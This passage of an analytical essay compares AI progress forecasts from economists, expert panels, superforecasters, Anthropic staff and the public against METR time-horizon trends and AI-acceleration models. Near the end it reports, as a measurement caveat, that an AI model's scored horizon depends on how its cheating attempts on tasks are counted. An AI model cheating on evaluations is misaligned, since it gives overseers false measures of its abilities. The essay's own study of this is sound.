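| Each economist is unsure which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Economists disagree about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

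Most of the spread comes from each economist's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between economists. In the rapid scenario, the typical economist gave an 80 percent chance that growth in the late 2040s would be between 1 and 7 percent, a range that includes both a weak economy and the fastest sustained growth in modern US history. For growth in 2030, disagreement about the economy is roughly fifty times as large as disagreement about AI.

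The last row is so small partly because economists' median forecasts imply that rapid AI progress would add only about one percentage point to growth by 2030. The middle half of economists put the probability of rapid progress between 7 and 20 percent, which is a large disagreement in relative terms, but moving from 7 to 20 percent raises expected growth by only about 0.13 points. Karger and colleagues illustrate the method with two hypothetical forecasters. One expects 8 percent growth in the rapid scenario and gives it a 40 percent chance, while the other expects 6 percent growth and gives it a 10 percent chance. In this example, disagreement about AI contributes more than three times as much as disagreement about the economy.

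The method also counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about the economy. Respondents gave full ranges only for the outright forecast and the rapid scenario, so Karger and colleagues had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios into one. But economists differed most about slow progress, and the middle half of them gave it a probability between 17 and 60 percent. Suppose two economists both give the rapid scenario 14 percent, but one gives slow progress 17 percent and the other 60. Using the median growth forecasts, the first would expect growth of about 2.5 percent if progress isn't rapid, and the second about 2.2 percent. The method would count this gap as disagreement about the economy. A rough correction moves about 2 percent of the total variance from the second row to the fourth, which makes the fourth row several times larger but still much smaller than the second.

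The problem is more serious for 2050, because the scenarios fix what AI can do in 2030 but leave the next twenty years open. In the blog post *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), Bayesian Investor, a superforecaster who took the survey, reports having expected machines to replace most human labor during the 2030s after either moderate or rapid progress. Another respondent could assume that AI stops improving in 2030. Their growth forecasts would differ widely because they disagree about AI, but the difference would appear in the table as a disagreement about the economy. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have pictured different AI abilities within a scenario. They think the effect was limited because the written explanations were broadly consistent, an argument that is more convincing for 2030 than for 2050.

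The balance between doubt and disagreement also depends on the subject. Across the questions in LEAP's first waves, Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation, compared with about a sixth for economists' forecasts of growth in 2030. Many of LEAP's questions were about AI itself. Experts disagree about AI, but little of that disagreement shows up in economists' growth forecasts.

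### LEAP's economic wave

LEAP gave its panel a shorter version of the survey between February 9 and March 2, 2026. The medians below are before any reweighting.

| | Karger and colleagues' economists | LEAP's economists | All LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Growth in 2030, outright | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Growth in 2030, if rapid | 3.3% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
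| Growth in 2050, outright | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Growth in 2050, if rapid | 3.5% | 4.0% | 5.0% |

LEAP's 54 economists assigned rapid progress twice the probability but still expected the same growth by 2030. This fits the variance figures. If rapid progress adds less than a percentage point to growth, raising its probability by ten percentage points adds less than a tenth of a point to expected growth.

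The higher probability may reflect timing, since LEAP's economists all answered near the end of the other survey's run. It may also reflect LEAP's recruitment of economists who work on AI. The 2050 figures are harder to compare because, according to Bayesian Investor, LEAP asked for average growth between 2030 and 2050, while Karger and colleagues report growth over the last five years of that period.

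LEAP's panelists forecast economic growth again in the summer, this time for advanced economies as a whole. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected growth of 5 percent in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, with a one-in-ten chance of 10 percent or more. These economies have grown by about 2 percent a year for two decades. For poorer countries, which grew by 4.4 percent in 2025, the median forecast was close to 6 percent even with rapid progress. Some panelists thought AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close off the usual route out of poverty.

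### The case for slow adoption

When economists explained why capable AI would change growth so little, they most often cited slow and uneven adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity measurably. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little until they redesigned their factories. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), the National Academies likewise expect the full benefits of AI to require new skills and new ways of organizing work.

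The economists estimated that generative AI would assist with 10 percent of US work hours in 2030, up from about 3 percent in 2024. Even in the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, they expected it to assist with only 24 percent of work hours that year and 62 percent in 2050.

Bottlenecks are the other main argument. Power plants, chip factories and data centers take years to build. Work that AI can't do also limits the gains, as it does in a research laboratory. In a simple model, AI does a share *s* of all work at no cost, workers move to what is left, and the economy needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions. Output then rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − *s*), so automating half of the work doubles output. This adds about 3.5 percentage points a year to growth if it takes 20 years, and about 1.7 if it takes 40.

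Growth forecasts for a given period also depend on when economists expect adoption to happen, because adoption raises growth only while it is under way. One economist in the survey pointed out that if the boom came between 2040 and 2045, growth in the following five years could be much lower. A modest forecast for the late 2040s might therefore come from someone who expects a large boom earlier.

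Early data gave economists little reason to expect a break from past trends. Ma (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the data*, quotes the economist Torsten Slok, who thought AI might follow a J-curve, with gains appearing only after a delay, but added, "Maybe not." Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but it was not linked to whether firms had adopted AI. Neither result shows that large effects have started across the economy, though they could still come later.

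### The case that economists expect too little

The rapid scenario describes a different kind of technology from electricity. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) says AI may be just the latest general-purpose technology, but also sees a case that automating intelligence has broader effects. AI that outperforms managers and engineers could redesign a factory around itself, which an electric motor couldn't do. Bayesian Investor expects new companies staffed mostly by AI to displace the old ones before they adapt. The speed of adoption would then depend on what AI can do, so economists couldn't infer it from the history of earlier inventions.

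In the same simple model, output rises tenfold if AI does 90 percent of the work, which adds about 12 percentage points a year to growth over 20 years. The economists' medians imply that the US economy would be 25 percent larger in 2050 with rapid progress than on their outright forecast. To produce that gain in the model, AI would have to take over about a fifth of the work, or a quarter after allowing for the smaller workforce. Both shares are low if AI and robots have been better than people at most tasks, and no more expensive, for twenty years. The true share would be higher because the outright forecast already includes some AI, but it would hardly be close to most of the work.

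Economies grow when they have more workers, and human-level AI might remove the limit on the number of workers, which earlier inventions left in place. Bayesian Investor argues that copying AI systems and building robots would have the same effect as very fast population growth. The post forecast growth of 32 percent a year from 2030 to 2050, with an 80 percent range from 11 to 85 percent. At 32 percent, the economy would become about 258 times larger in twenty years, compared with doubling at the economists' 3.5 percent.

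Economists' own models cover almost as wide a range. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise US productivity by 0.71 percent over ten years with Anton Korinek's scenarios, in which growth reaches 18 percent a year. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) at the Anthropic Institute modeled the years to 2030. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15 percent a year, which would double the economy in five years. These are scenarios, not forecasts, and the institute belongs to a company that sells AI. But the extreme scenario shows that an economic model can produce explosive growth without AI doing everything, if the change comes quickly enough.

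Some features of the survey may have lowered the forecasts. Karger and colleagues accept that respondents may have stayed too close to the historical data, which the survey displayed prominently. The occupation forecasts are consistent with this. In the rapid scenario, economists expected white-collar jobs to remain about a fifth of the labor force through 2050 and blue-collar jobs to fall from 13 to 8 percent. That continues an old trend away from industrial work, although in that scenario AI surpasses all paralegals and clerical workers. Bayesian Investor also suspects that the AI company employees who expected the most from AI were too busy to answer. The survey's list of industry professionals had 2,209 entries, including duplicates, and 30 people on it completed the survey.

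The case for slow adoption is strong for 2030, when firms will have had little time to reorganize, but much weaker for 2050. A median forecast of 3.5 percent seems too low for the rapid scenario as written, unless governments hold AI back or the work still left to humans proves very hard to do without. Nobody can check that forecast for decades, but the forecasts of AI use are for 2030. If AI is assisting with far more than 24 percent of work hours by then, adoption will have been faster than the typical economist expected even with rapid progress.

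## The same questions put to different groups

Employees of AI companies are hard to survey. Few of them answered the economists' survey, and people from leading laboratories make up a smaller share of LEAP's participants than of its invitation lists. The AI company Anthropic could reach its own employees directly, and in August 2026 it polled them and a sample of US adults, asking both groups mostly the same questions. When two groups answer the same question differently, the wording is unlikely to be the cause, so comparisons like this one show how much the results depend on who answers.

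### Anthropic's staff and the American public

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 percent of staff and 39 percent of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. This was one of eight tasks, the easiest of which was everyday emails. Respondents judged when AI could do each task as well as a skilled professional, whether or not companies would use it.

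Park (2026), in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the report, says that 1,334 employees from all departments answered an internal poll between August 9 and 12. The polling company Morning Consult questioned 10,980 adults between August 11 and 23. Half of the adults answered about 2027 and half about 2030, so the 39 percent comes from at most about 5,500 people, which is still a large sample.

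The adults belonged to an online panel that people choose to join, so their poll has no response rate in the usual sense. Morning Consult weighted the answers to match the population by age, sex, race, education, region and income, but weighting can't add people who never go online. Anthropic did not weight its staff's answers, and employees who expect the most from AI may have been the most likely to reply. That could explain only part of the gap. If the staff who didn't reply had the same views as the public, the share across the company would still be 65 percent if half had replied, and 56 percent if only a third had.

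The public poll offered a "don't know" option, which 12 to 21 percent of adults chose, depending on the question. Staff could only skip a question. Sacher and colleagues left out the "don't know" answers, which makes the public look more confident in AI than it was. Counting those people as not expecting the discovery would lower the public's figure to between 31 and 34 percent. When Morning Consult repeated the questions in September with 7,613 adults, the figure rose from 39 to 44 percent. This was the largest change on any question, but it was small compared with the gap between the groups.

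Staff and the public hardly disagreed about what AI could already do, which is evidence against the simplest explanation of the gap, that employees had seen powerful systems the public hadn't. If employees had been thinking of those systems, they should have rated AI's current abilities higher too. They may instead have noticed how quickly the systems were improving, or how much work the systems saved. On tasks that suit AI, 59 percent of staff said it cut the time to a quarter or less, compared with 26 percent of adults who use AI at work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked.

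But these employees differ from the other groups in more than experience. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes a company built around the fear that AI could end humanity, and people who already expected AI to become extremely powerful had more reason to join it. Anthropic is also now a public company worth $1 trillion, and its shareholders benefit when investors expect rapid progress. Its own research institute wrote the report, though it stresses that the staff's answers are not the company's plans or forecasts. None of this suggests that employees lied, since they gain nothing from an answer in an internal poll, but a financial stake can make a belief more attractive.

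Anthropic could separate some of these causes by comparing new employees with long-serving ones. If working with AI every day makes people expect more from it, new employees should give more cautious answers. If the company mainly attracts people who already expect a lot, the two groups should answer much alike.

The same question can refer to different things for different people. On average, staff expected AI to be able to do 75 percent of their own work by 2030, while employed adults expected 28 percent. A programmer and a nurse answering this question are judging different jobs, so their answers could differ even if they agreed completely about AI. The question about a Nobel-level discovery avoids this problem because the event is the same for everyone.

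Sacher and colleagues also put each person's answers into an economic model to calculate the US growth in 2030 that they implied, though neither group was asked to predict growth. The median was 17.1 percent for staff and 5.4 percent for adults, and beliefs about how much time AI saves accounted for the largest part of the difference. The adults' figure is well above the 3.3 percent a year that economists expected up to 2030 even with rapid AI progress. Members of the public usually expect less from AI than experts do, so the high figure is more likely to come from the model than from unusual optimism.

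Among both staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two groups therefore seem to differ more in what they expect AI to do than in how they think it will affect jobs. Economists, by contrast, disagreed about growth mostly because they expected different effects from the same level of AI.

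### Small differences between expert fields

Murphy and colleagues used LEAP to compare computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy researchers on the questions where it is clear whether a higher or lower answer means more AI progress. They compared each of the six pairs of groups on 68 forecasts, for a total of 408 tests. Only 32 of the differences (7.8 percent) were statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

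The institute considers the 32 significant results similar to what chance would produce. Chance alone would give about 20, so 32 is somewhat high, but significant results tend to cluster when the same people answer many of the questions, as they did here. Either way, the answers don't support the popular idea that economists are skeptical about AI while people in the industry are enthusiastic.

They also don't show that the fields agree exactly, because groups of this size can differ a lot without a test detecting it. On the question about a Millennium Prize problem, for example, experts' answers for 2040 varied so much that the averages for 76 industry staff and 68 economists would have to differ by roughly 15 percentage points for a test to usually detect the difference.

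The industry group also includes few people from the companies that build the most advanced models. Only 20 of its 76 members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The industry list had the lowest participation as well:

| List | People on the list | Completed a survey | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
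| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

(The groups that Murphy and colleagues compare are larger, partly because they also include people whom other invitees recommended, and they are based on each person's current job.)

LEAP's result is therefore compatible with Anthropic's. Even if all 20 people from the leading companies had given higher answers than the other 56 people in the industry group, they would have raised the group's median only to about the 68th percentile of those 56 answers. A shift of that size could easily go unnoticed in a single comparison, though it would probably have been visible if it had occurred on dozens of questions. Anthropic also compared its staff with the public, not with other experts, so its 52-point gap doesn't measure how far its staff's views are from those of computer scientists at universities.

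The similarity between fields also suggests that recruitment through personal contacts is a likelier reason than policy work for the national security specialists giving such early dates.

Larger differences appear when LEAP's experts are set against the other groups. The public expected less AI progress than experts in 71 percent of the comparable forecasts and more in 21 percent. Superforecasters were statistically indistinguishable from experts in 69 percent, expected less progress in 26 percent and expected more in 4 percent. These are two of the forecasts:

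| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars, 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Share of sales of newly approved drugs that comes from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |

Superforecasters were usually more cautious than experts where the two groups differed, as in the first row. Drug discovery was the only subject in the first three waves on which they expected more than experts did.

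Group medians can make the groups seem further apart than they are. Murphy and colleagues find that in a randomly chosen pair of one expert and one member of the public, the expert expects faster progress only 16 percent more often than chance. Many people in the public sample expected faster progress than many of the experts did.

Rushing through the survey or misunderstanding it is unlikely to be the main reason for the public's lower forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had not, and neither group systematically expected more progress than the other.

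### Where AI researchers studied

The AI Impacts surveys draw on a single profession, but its members' answers vary. About 15 percent of the researchers invited in 2023 took part, roughly twice LEAP's rate. Grace and colleagues checked for participation bias by comparing response rates across groups of researchers, and found similar rates for most groups.

This is good evidence that no easily identified group dominated the sample. It doesn't show whether researchers with strong views about advanced AI were more likely to respond, because the views of the people who ignored the invitation are unknown. Those people make up 85 percent of the total, so even a modest difference would matter. Suppose that 50 percent of respondents think high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is more likely than not by a certain year, but only 40 percent of the others do. The share among everyone invited would then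 be

0.15 × 50 + 0.85 × 40 = 7.5 + 34 = 41.5

or 41.5 percent, much closer to the answer of the people who didn't respond.

Forecasts varied little with where respondents had published and much more with where they had studied. In all three surveys, researchers with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America. For the 2016 survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* puts the 50 percent date 30 years away for the Asian group and 74 years away for the North American group.

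Both groups had published at the same leading conferences, so a difference in technical knowledge is an unlikely explanation. People in different countries may have different attitudes toward technology, or may understand a phrase such as "every task" differently. The people who chose to respond may also have represented researchers in one region better than those in the other. The surveys don't provide enough evidence to choose between these explanations.

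Whatever the cause of this regional difference, a growing share of conference authors who had studied in Asia would make the combined forecast earlier, even if no researcher had changed their mind. AI Impacts could test whether this explains changes between surveys by recalculating each survey's date with the same regional mix.

### Superforecasters on when AI will match them

In LEAP's fifth wave, superforecasters, experts and members of the public predicted when AI would beat the score that superforecasters set in 2024 on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting accuracy. The median superforecaster expected this to happen by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

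Superforecasters usually expect AI to progress more slowly than experts do, but they gave the earliest date for their own skill, so people evidently don't always see their own work as the hardest to automate. AI researchers, by contrast, expected in 2023 that machines would take over surgery before their own occupation.

The Forecasting Research Institute's blog post about the results called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on AI forecasting. The nuance that Good Judgment found missing from the post was that many of the people who gave early dates had also explained why beating the benchmark would mean little:

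- The human score comes from one exercise in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty.
- Many of the questions are about weather, sports or financial data, where having the data helps more than good judgment does.
- Several AI systems take the test every two weeks, so one of them may eventually beat the score by luck.

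It is easy to underestimate how much repeated testing raises the chance of a lucky win. Suppose ten systems take the test in each of 26 rounds a year, and each has a 1 percent chance of beating the score by luck on each attempt. If the results were independent, the chance of at least one lucky win in a year would be 1 − 0.99^260, or about 93 percent. Real AI systems tend to make similar mistakes, which would lower that figure, but repeated testing would still make the first win come earlier.

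Good Judgment was right that predicting an early date for the benchmark is not the same as predicting an early date for AI becoming the better forecaster, but its criticism of the blog post goes too far. The post mentioned that the significance of the achievement was debated, and superforecasters had given the earliest date. Superforecasters still led the benchmark's overall ranking at the time, and Good Judgment described them as almost 50 percent more accurate than the closest AI on the questions taken from forecasting markets.

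Contests later in 2026 avoided some of the benchmark's problems, because people and AI systems answered the same new questions. In September, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest that no AI had won before, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* compares a team of ten professional forecasters with one of the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August. The professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

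These results don't settle LEAP's question, which was about ForecastBench, and the professionals in the Metaculus comparison were not necessarily superforecasters. The results are also weak evidence about questions that take years to resolve. But a tie in mid-2026 makes 2033 look much too late, and even 2028 could be too late. Superforecasters were probably the closest of the three groups. They may have done better because they knew the task well, or simply because they gave the earliest date when AI was advancing faster than most people expected.

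### What each group knows

Employees of AI companies have the best view of what is coming next, because they use new systems before anyone else and see which problems each new model solves. Access to an unreleased model may put them months ahead of outsiders, which should help most with forecasts for the next year or two and much less with forecasts for 2050. But employees also have a financial stake in AI, and people who expect less from it probably work elsewhere. To correct for this, a reader could give more weight to what employees report about their work than to the dates they predict, since outsiders can measure whether a task now takes a quarter of the time.

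Academic researchers are more numerous, and most of them don't work for the companies whose prospects they are judging. But only 7.6 percent of respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey had thought extensively about the timing of advanced AI. Many of the others probably worked out their answers while filling in the questionnaire, which may be one reason small changes in wording had such large effects.

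Superforecasters are the only group whose members were chosen for their accuracy. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2 percent in one year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, and follow-up research found that they stayed accurate over several years. However, their records come mainly from geopolitical questions that were resolved fairly soon, and they have been less accurate than specialists at forecasting AI benchmarks. Knowing how often dramatic changes fail to happen is useful in any field, including AI, but it can mislead forecasters when a technology is improving unusually fast.

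For the most distant dates, the choice between experts and superforecasters hardly matters. Their median dates on LEAP's AGI question were three years apart, while the typical expert's own range, from the 25th to the 75th percentile, spanned 26 years. The choice matters more for forecasts such as the share of rides in self-driving cars in 2030, where the experts' figure is two and a half times the superforecasters'. LEAP will be able to score that forecast within a few years, so readers will then be able to compare the groups by accuracy rather than reputation.

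## Weighing surveys against trend extrapolation

Forecasters can also predict a date without surveying anyone, by extending several years of measurements of AI progress into the future. The best-known series of such measurements is METR's *time horizon*, which tracks the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete. In spring 2026 LEAP's panel forecast the same series, so the survey can be compared directly with the trend.

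### How the time horizon works

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a chosen success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the horizon is measured. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. The AI system then attempts each task, typically six times. METR fits a curve to the system's chance of success, which falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses the chosen rate. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

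An eight-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI systems usually finish them several times faster. It doesn't mean that a system can do an experienced employee's daily work, because METR's testers start each task without knowing the project, as a new contractor would, and a computer can check the result. Success rates also vary widely among tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

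*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 50 percent horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which collects METR's results, gives a shorter doubling time of 129 days for the period after 2023, with a margin of error from 104 to 158 days. According to METR, the 80 percent horizon has followed a very similar trend.

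If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the wait for any target is

months needed = doubling time × log2(target ÷ current)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings. Going from 2 hours to 16 hours requires three doublings, which would take 21 months with a seven-month doubling time and 12 months with a four-month one.

### LEAP's panel against the trend

LEAP's eighth wave included a question about when an AI model will reach 80 percent success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest measured 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours. Getting from there to eight hours takes log2(8 ÷ 1.5), or about 2.4 doublings:

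- 7 months × 2.415 = 16.9 months, or about September 2027
- 4 months × 2.415 = 9.7 months, or about February 2027

Even the slower trend reaches eight hours before the superforecasters' date and more than two years before the experts' date. To reach eight hours as late as the middle of 2030, the horizon would have to double only every 21 months, a third as fast as the slower historical trend.

The panel's short-term forecasts make this harder to explain. Panelists predicted the longest 80 percent horizon that any system would reach by the end of 2026, and the medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Rising from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling every seven months, so the median expert expected the long-run trend to continue until December. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes only about 1.2 more doublings, but the experts' median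 date for 8 hours is another three and a half years away. Together, the two medians imply that the doubling time would jump from seven months to nearly three years at the start of 2027. For superforecasters, it would rise to about 15 months.

The medians may come from different people, so perhaps no single panelist believed this. Some may have thought the trend was about to slow sharply. Others may have been thinking of a real day's work when they gave a year, and of a score on METR's test when they gave a number of hours.

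The starting point of the extrapolation is also questionable. The 1.5-hour result came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was released in February. METR plots its trend by release date, so counting from April makes the extrapolated dates about two months too late. But the highest score is usually partly due to luck in measurement, so extrapolating from it tends to give dates that are too early.

### Scoring the forecasts for 2026

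On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. This was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year. It was 18 minutes below the experts' median and 24 minutes below the superforecasters'.

From 3.1 hours, reaching eight takes about 1.4 doublings. Counting from the model's release in April, the seven-month trend gets there in early 2027 and the four-month trend in the fall of 2026. Both dates depend on an imprecise measurement, as Metavert's figures show:

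| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4) | 49 min (21–105) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6) | 70 min (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 6.4 h (3.9–11.6) | 90 min (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 5.7 h (3.1–12.8) | 54 min (24–109) |
| Mythos Preview (early) | Apr 2026 | 17.4 h (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 h (1.6–6.7) |

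If the true 80 percent horizon of Mythos Preview was 1.6 hours, a trend that doubles every seven months reaches eight hours in August 2027. If it was 6.7 hours, the trend reached eight hours in June 2026. Measurement error moves the date by more than a year, while assuming a doubling time of four months instead of seven moves it by only about four months. Which system is ahead can also depend on whether the 50 or 80 percent horizon is used. Opus 4.6 had nearly twice the 50 percent horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but a shorter 80 percent horizon.

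The expert and superforecaster medians were almost certainly too low as well. A later model would have to beat Mythos Preview by only 13 percent to pass 3.5 hours, and several stronger models have followed. METR (2026) evaluated one of them, Mythos 5.2, and found "a substantial step above Fable 5.1" on tasks with checkable answers. If the old trends had continued from April, the 80 percent horizon at the end of the year would be about 7 hours at the slower rate and 13 at the faster one.

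The size of the panel's error will depend partly on a change in the test. When Metavert read METR's results page in October, the newest figures listed were still from May. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a new round of evaluations in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially. A horizon measured on the new tasks may not be strictly comparable with the 1.5-hour horizon that panelists saw.

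People who extrapolated the trend made mistakes too. On January 14, 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted a 50 percent horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly more than the long-run trend implied. The record was then about five hours. Seven weeks later, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative.

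A more aggressive forecast, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, overestimated the pace of progress. It assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo raised to 75 percent in July. So by mid-2026 the panel's forecasts looked too slow, the plain trend somewhat slow, and the accelerating scenario too fast.

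### A model in which AI speeds up its own development

A plain extrapolation assumes a constant doubling time. The AI Futures Project instead uses a model in which AI takes over part of the research, so the research speeds up and the next systems arrive sooner. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines one milestone, the Automated Coder, as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In that update, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

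The model first used METR's time horizon to estimate how much progress this would take, but nobody knows which horizon would be enough. A company might be able to do without its engineers once AI can do month-long tasks, or it might need AI to have skills that time horizons don't measure, such as knowing which software to build. By August 2026 the forecasters had added two other measures, the revenue of the leading AI company and *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it.

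The simplest version of the uplift method uses the same formula as the time horizon method. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the quantity that doubles is the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a required uplift of 20. The wait is then 5 × log2(19 ÷ 1), or about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in the spring of 2028. The required uplift is easier to estimate than the required time horizon, but the current uplift is less certain than the current time horizon because much of the evidence comes from engineers' estimates of their own speed.

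### Twice as fast at Anthropic

The forecasters revised these dates in November, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power and staffing. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

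Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, the rate of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

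METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert the result into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. Taking 80 percent of the extra 0.9 gives about the same figure (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at less than 4 percent.

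They then estimated when a *Superhuman AI Researcher* will arrive. This is roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their methods gave these dates:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| The full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
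| Extending growth in software research uplift per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that employees report | Mid-2028 |

All the forecasters now expect this milestone in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

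The five methods agree to within about sixteen months, but they aren't independent, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. Several use data from Anthropic, and METR's report was the largest influence on the final forecasts. If METR overestimated the acceleration, or if Anthropic is unusual, several of the dates would shift together.

The February 2027 date needs particular caution. Lifland and colleagues got it by discarding every run of their model that didn't match METR's estimate. In most of the remaining runs, the speed-up from AI was growing very quickly by November, so those runs reached the milestone soon afterward. But when an event happens that a model gave less than a 4 percent chance, the model's structure may be wrong, and discarding runs can't correct that. When the forecasters also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, which implies slower growth, the dates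 became later. They describe their analysis of what went wrong as highly preliminary.

A 1.7-fold speed-up in progress also requires much more than a 1.7-fold speed-up in researchers' work, because faster researchers still have to wait for their experiments to run. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measures a speed-up in researchers' work. METR gave people eight hours to speed up a program for training a model, and randomly assigned them one of two AI systems. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot with a single task, and it compared a newer AI system with an older one, so it doesn't show how fast either group would have been without AI.

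### Reasons to distrust the line

According to Metavert, only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's previous test suite take people 16 hours or longer, and METR warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. The estimates also depend on how METR counts cheating. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the 50 percent horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. The highest is about 4.6 doublings above the lowest, or a year and a half of progress at the recent rate.

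Small errors in the doubling time also compound quickly, so the trend is useful for forecasting 2027 but of very little use for 2031. METR's margin of error for the recent doubling time runs from 104 to 158 days. The faster rate gives a horizon 2.3 times as long as the slower one after one year, and 64 times as long after five years.

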